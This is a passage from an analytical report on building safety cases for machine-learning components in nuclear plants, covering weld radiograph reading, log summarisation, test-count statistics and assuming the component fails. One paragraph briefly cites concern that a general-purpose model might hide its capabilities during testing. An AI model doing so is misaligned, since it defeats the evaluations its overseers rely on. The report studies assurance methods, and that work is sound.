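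The most serious problem is that, as ONR notes, a person can validate a narrow model's finding on a radiograph more easily than the output of a general-purpose generative model. A radiographer who doubts a mark can look at that spot on the film, but a planner who wants to know what a summary left out has to read the whole log, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

The plant can depend less on that check by using ordinary software to print every entry that engineers tagged as safety-related, word for word, below the summary. Suppose the model omits 5% of the essential facts, and 10% of all the essential facts are in entries that nobody tagged. If the two failures are independent, 0.5% of the essential facts are missing from the page. If vague entries are both less likely to be tagged and harder to summarise, the figure could be as high as 5%.

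The plant could also start with a trial in which planners read the summary, then the full log, and record what the summary omitted. ONR supports gathering evidence during early operation, with stricter controls at first, provided the system can fail safely. The log tool would meet that condition during the trial because the planners would still read the full log.

### Safety cases that start from capabilities

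Companies that train general-purpose models can't list every use, so they need another way to state what a safety case covers. Habli and colleagues call this a shift from context to capability, and they keep the two kinds of argument in separate modules. The system's safety case can rest on a module for a purpose-specific model, a module for a general-purpose one, or a purpose-specific module with an optional link to the general-purpose module beneath it. The log tool would use the last structure. The plant would write the module for summarising, and the supplier would write the one for the underlying model.

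The top claim in the general-purpose module is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each capability, the writer argues either that it can't cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The controls might be the model's own trustworthy behaviour or oversight by other AI systems that the writer can show are credible. The writer also has to define "unacceptable outcomes", which would otherwise be open to any interpretation.

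Habli and colleagues are uneasy about separating capability from context, because safety depends on where and how people use a system. A model that explains how to make a pathogen causes harm only if someone has the intent and the materials. They accept that some behaviours are worrying in any setting, such as hiding capabilities during testing. They want developers to show with high confidence that the model doesn't have these behaviours, and to assess the safety risk once the context is known. They note that research on how to argue that a model lacks such behaviours is at an early stage and has not had independent scrutiny.

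A supplier's capability argument would give only limited support to a plant's safety case. The supplier mostly tries to show that the model can't or won't do something dangerous, such as helping to build a weapon, whereas the plant has to show that the model reliably does something useful, such as detecting a hot bearing.

Lee and colleagues offer a template that could cover more of the plant's problem. It includes claims about capabilities and constraints, and when there is no fixed correct answer, it allows the AI to be evaluated by comparing it with the existing process. They illustrate it with a system that evaluates government tenders. For the log tool, the plant might find that planners overlook 8% of essential facts when they work alone and 3% when they use the tool. That would be good evidence of a benefit, but as Lee and colleagues recognise, the existing process may never have been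 formally certified. If 8% was already too many, the improvement doesn't show that 3% is safe enough.

OpenAI's documents define the scope of a model without naming a use. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that fall into legal classes under Californian and EU law. *Path to Astra*, from September, uses a capability threshold. It classifies the Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That classification matters to a plant that plans to connect such a model to its network, but it doesn't measure how well the model writes summaries.

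Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* tied the safety argument to a training run, calling for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

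In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models during research, tests and monitors them during internal use, and guards against misuse and misbehaviour after release. These stages suit a developer because its risks change when more people gain access to a model. But the public release stage covers both a student's essay and a reactor's maintenance plan, so the plant's operator still has to write the safety argument for using the model on its own pumps.

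## Does a complete record show that the component is safe?

Suppose the record for the plant's weld-reading tool is complete, consistent and up to date. The tool's safety still depends on six premises, which are about the tool and the plant as well as the documents:

1. The system safety requirements cover the significant hazards.
2. The ML safety requirements capture the system safety requirements.
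3. The data requirements are sufficient, and the data meet them.
4. Training went as the record describes.
5. The tests represent operation.
6. The deployed component is the recorded one, and the plant uses it within its operating domain.

Any of these premises can be false even when the paperwork is complete. Adelard similarly argues that a system that meets all the published principles for AI may still not be effective, safe and secure. Doubts about the premises can also add up. An assessor who is 95% confident in each of the six may be only 70% confident that all are true, because six doubts of 5% can total 30%. A false premise removes part of the reason for thinking the tool is safe, though it doesn't make the tool dangerous.

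### How each premise can fail

To show that the requirements cover the hazards, a team can offer its hazard analysis, outside reviews and records of past accidents. Adelard notes that the usual methods of analysis depend on knowing how each part responds to its inputs and how it can fail, and engineers normally know neither for a trained model. It recommends research to compile typical AI faults into a set of prompts for analysts. Without such prompts, a team could approve a hazard log that treats the weld tool's false alarms only as an expense, even though grinding out and rewelding a sound joint can create a new defect. False alarms therefore need a safety limit too, and if the hazard log omits it, the later documents probably will as well.

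Calculations, simulations and expert reviews can support the claim that the ML requirements capture the system requirements. They can't close the semantic gap, and a tool can meet an overall rate despite a serious weakness. If 8% of defects are lack of fusion, usually a more dangerous flaw than a pore, a tool could miss all of them and still meet the 90% requirement. Adelard suggests that requirements could specify better performance on larger defects or in particular structures.

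Dataset checks and label audits provide evidence about the data, but Adelard thinks it will be difficult, if not impossible, to show that data requirements are enough to produce the right behaviour. Its example is a medical model that learns to recognise a hospital's name on X-rays because most of the positive examples came from that hospital. Weld films also carry identification marks. If one workshop made most of the defective welds, the tool could learn to recognise that workshop's code, even if every label is correct and the dataset contains enough defects of every type.

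Logs, hashes and replayed training steps can show that training went as recorded. But a log may list every setting the developers chose and omit a default they never noticed. For example, an image library might by default reduce 65,536 shades of grey to 256, which could erase faint defects from the images before training begins.

Comparing the test data with conditions at the plant and running trials there provide evidence that the tests represent operation. Adelard warns that splitting one dataset into training and test parts can show that a model fits the data, but can't reveal a fault that both parts share. A tool that had learned to recognise the workshop's code would pass such a test.

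A hash shows that the plant is running the recorded files, and usage logs show what it runs them on. ONR and the Environment Agency list changes that would leave the files untouched, such as new digital hardware that may round numbers differently, or an organisation's tolerance of defects, which may change over the years. If the plant starts to repair smaller pores, the hash still matches, but the model learned from labels based on the old limit. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs would not detect this, because the films look the same.

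If there were enough tests and they represented the conditions of operation, they would expose a bad model, so the quality of the training data and the accuracy of the log would matter much less. Tests would not make up for a hazard that nobody identified, because nobody would test for it.

### How many tests a low failure rate takes

A demand is an occasion on which the component has to work, such as a film that shows a defect in need of repair. If a component fails with probability *p* on each demand, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, testers need enough tests without a failure to bring this down to 0.05:

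*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The table applies this to the weld tool, assuming again that 1% of welds have a defect that needs repair.

| Claimed limit on missed defects | Defects to find without a miss | Welds to inspect to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 29,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 3 million |

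Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the tool misses one defect, the number rises to about 47,400.

The tests also have to be independent. If 30,000 images show only 300 defects, with 100 nearly identical images of each, they support a limit of about 1 in 100. The labels would also have to be far more accurate than usual. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, about 30 of the 30,000 welds labelled as needing repair don't need it, and a perfect tool would appear to fail about 30 times.

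More tests from the same test set won't uncover failures in conditions that the set leaves out. Suppose the set contains no films of a condition that accounts for 1% of demands, and the tool misses half the defects in that condition. Its true failure probability is then at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times the claimed limit.

Operating experience can add to the evidence from tests. Participants in the 2023 sandbox thought that a record of reliable use might support lower reliability claims for robots with AI components, because such robots may run for many hours. The weld tool would gain experience more slowly. At 50 defects a year, it would need six years to encounter 299 defects and about 600 years to encounter 30,000. The plant would also have to confirm by other means that the tool had found each defect. Retraining would restart the count, because even a change in the order of the training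 data can significantly alter a model.

### The case for crediting good process

Defenders of AMLAS can reply that conventional safety software doesn't rely on testing alone either. Adelard explains that in British nuclear practice, the justification for a computer-based system has two parts: "production excellence", or evidence that the developers followed good practice from the first specification to the finished system, and a thorough independent assessment of the result. AMLAS similarly calls for evidence from the requirements, data and training stages, followed by independent verification. If each stage makes a bad model less likely, testing doesn't have to supply all the evidence that the model is safe.

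Bayesian inference, which combines earlier evidence with test results, can quantify this argument. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) includes a conservative form of it among the approaches to increasing reliability claims. Suppose the process evidence justifies 80% confidence that the weld tool misses only 1 defect in 100,000, and that otherwise it misses 1 in 1,000. About 1,600 tests without a miss would then raise the confidence to 95%, compared with the 30,000 needed without earlier evidence.

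This saving depends heavily on the assumptions. The number of tests rises to about 3,000 if the initial confidence is 50%, and to about 8,200 if the initial confidence is 80% but a bad tool misses 1 defect in 5,000. Justifying such assumptions would require knowing how often teams that follow AMLAS produce bad models, and how bad those models are. The published applications show that teams can follow the method, but not that the resulting components fail less often than others.

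Adelard's doubts about process evidence are the main objection to relying on a complete record. In an ordinary project, engineers can use each phase to find and remove faults from the one before, but this is unlikely to work for a model with no readable design. Independent assessors have a similar problem because they can often only test the trained model from the outside, although they can analyse the code that runs it and prove that the code won't crash.

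AMLAS therefore provides good support for a modest claim, such as a 90% detection rate, when testers can collect enough defects and the process evidence gives reason to trust the data and labels. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would rest mainly on initial confidence that nobody can yet justify with data.

### The case for assuming failure

Participants in the 2023 sandbox who discussed the robotic glovebox took a much stricter view. They concluded that nobody could yet put a numerical claim on an AI component, and noted that earlier attempts to assign a safety integrity level to AI had failed. They also thought that a number could encourage the wrong behaviour. This concern is reasonable, because once a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 appears in a plant's risk calculation, someone can use it to justify removing another safeguard, even if the true rate is 1 in 100.

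ONR and the Environment Agency recommend that, until better techniques exist, analysts set the AI component's probability of failure to 1 where failure could have significant consequences. The operator then has to show that the whole system meets its requirements even if the AI component fails.

ONR's commissioned research has not yet produced those techniques. In 2021, ONR's consultants found that methods for validating AI systems were still under development. In April 2026, ONR reported that research had still found no suitable way to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. In its contribution to that research, Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software. But the research also found that operators could successfully use AI alongside non-AI technology in a wide range of nuclear applications.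 ONR sees signs that suitable architecture may allow an adequate demonstration of safety in some cases, but it gives no figures or worked example.

ONR's weld application seems to conflict with the 2023 conclusion, because it sets a numerical target of 90% detection at 95% confidence. ONR doesn't reconcile the two. One explanation is that the weld target is modest enough to test. Finding 29 defects out of 29 would support the target for similar films, but would provide almost no evidence of meeting a limit 1,000 times stricter.

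One argument for architecture is that it can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose two independent inspections each miss no more than 1 defect in 100. Together they miss no more than 1 in 10,000. Testing each inspection separately takes 299 defects, or about 600 in total if they use different defects, instead of the 30,000 needed to test the combined miss rate directly. Confidence is slightly lower, because two claims at 95% confidence each give at least 90% confidence that both are true.

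This calculation fails if the inspections tend to miss the same defects. If the second inspection misses 1 in 10 of the defects that the first one misses, the combined miss rate is 1 in 1,000, and testing each inspection separately would not reveal this overlap. Pairing the weld tool with an ultrasonic inspection is better than pairing it with another model that reads the same film, because a poor exposure would affect both models.

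Sandbox participants also suggested voting, in which the system acts only if, for example, two of four models agree. Adelard warns that such models may share more significant causes of failure, such as incomplete requirements or incorrect training data. Shared causes could also matter in ONR's sludge application, where the preliminary target is for the AI to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. If the AI is right about each drop 90% of the time, it will succeed in 97% of sets when its errors are independent, but in only 90% when they come from a dirty lens that spoils all three drops at once.

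### What specification adds when the component earns no credit

Even if analysts assume that the component fails, with a probability of 1, it still needs a careful specification because it can fail in different ways. A robot arm might stop, drop its tool or hit the wall at full force. A weld tool might clear every film or mark every film for repair. To design protection against the worst case, engineers need to know everything the component can output and what the rest of the system does with it.

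Adelard says that the safety case for the whole system still needs an adequate understanding of five things about the component:

- its expected behaviour
- the inputs on which it should work
- what it does with other inputs
- its complete range of outputs
- how its behaviour may change over time

The statements of intended use, requirements, operating domain and data provide much of this. The training record adds less because nobody is relying on the model to be right.

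The statement of authority makes the largest difference for the weld tool. Suppose 1,000 welds have defects that need repair, the tool finds none of them, and a radiographer finds 90% of the defects in any films reviewed. If the tool is the second reader, the radiographer reviews every film and 100 defects get through. If the tool reads first and the radiographer reviews only one in ten of the films it clears, 910 get through. The rule therefore almost prohibits the second arrangement for important welds, unless later tests or barriers can deal with almost every defect.

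ONR and the Environment Agency recommend making the same pessimistic assumption about significant unintended consequences. If radiographers might stop looking at areas that the tool hasn't marked, a strict analyst would assume that they have stopped. If the tool also marks nothing, all 1,000 defects get through, even though the tool is officially advisory. To avoid that conclusion, the operator needs evidence such as the radiographers' unaided readings.

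The rule also leaves out how often failures occur. Suppose an AI controls a valve, and a conventional protection system fails to prevent an accident in 1 of every 10,000 dangerous moves the AI makes. The plant can expect an accident about once in 10,000 years if the AI makes one dangerous move a year, but about once in 27 years if it makes one a day. An operator who relies on the protection system therefore still needs a limit on how often the AI makes dangerous moves, which is another form of numerical claim about the AI. Adelard leaves failure frequency out of its risk table because it may be hard to determine for AI. A physical barrier avoids much of this problem if it can withstand every possible movement, as in the proposed glovebox containment, though repeated impacts might still weaken it.

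One objection is that the rule gives an excellent tool and a useless one the same credit, so developers have no safety reason to improve a model. Adelard observes that if a system is safe for every output within fixed bounds, it would be just as safe with a random number generator in place of the AI. The ALARP comparison partly answers this objection, because although safe bounds may make the risk tolerable, the operator must also show that the AI is a better choice than a conventional alternative. To show this, the operator needs performance requirements, representative data and test results, but the evidence doesn't have to support a figure such as 1 in 10,000.

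A safety case can assume that the component will fail, with little loss of usefulness, when ordinary software can check each answer before anyone uses it. Adelard gives the example of an AI that proposes designs, which can fail most of the time and still be useful because conventional tools can evaluate every proposal and select a good one.

The rule is most restrictive when a wrong answer looks plausible and nothing else can check it. Adelard rates the risk of a component with a minor effect on safety as low if people or monitors can detect its failures, and medium if they can't. For a component with a significant effect, the ratings are medium and high. Adelard accepts that using AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical applications. For those applications, a precise specification may help the operator recognise early that the plant needs a different technology.
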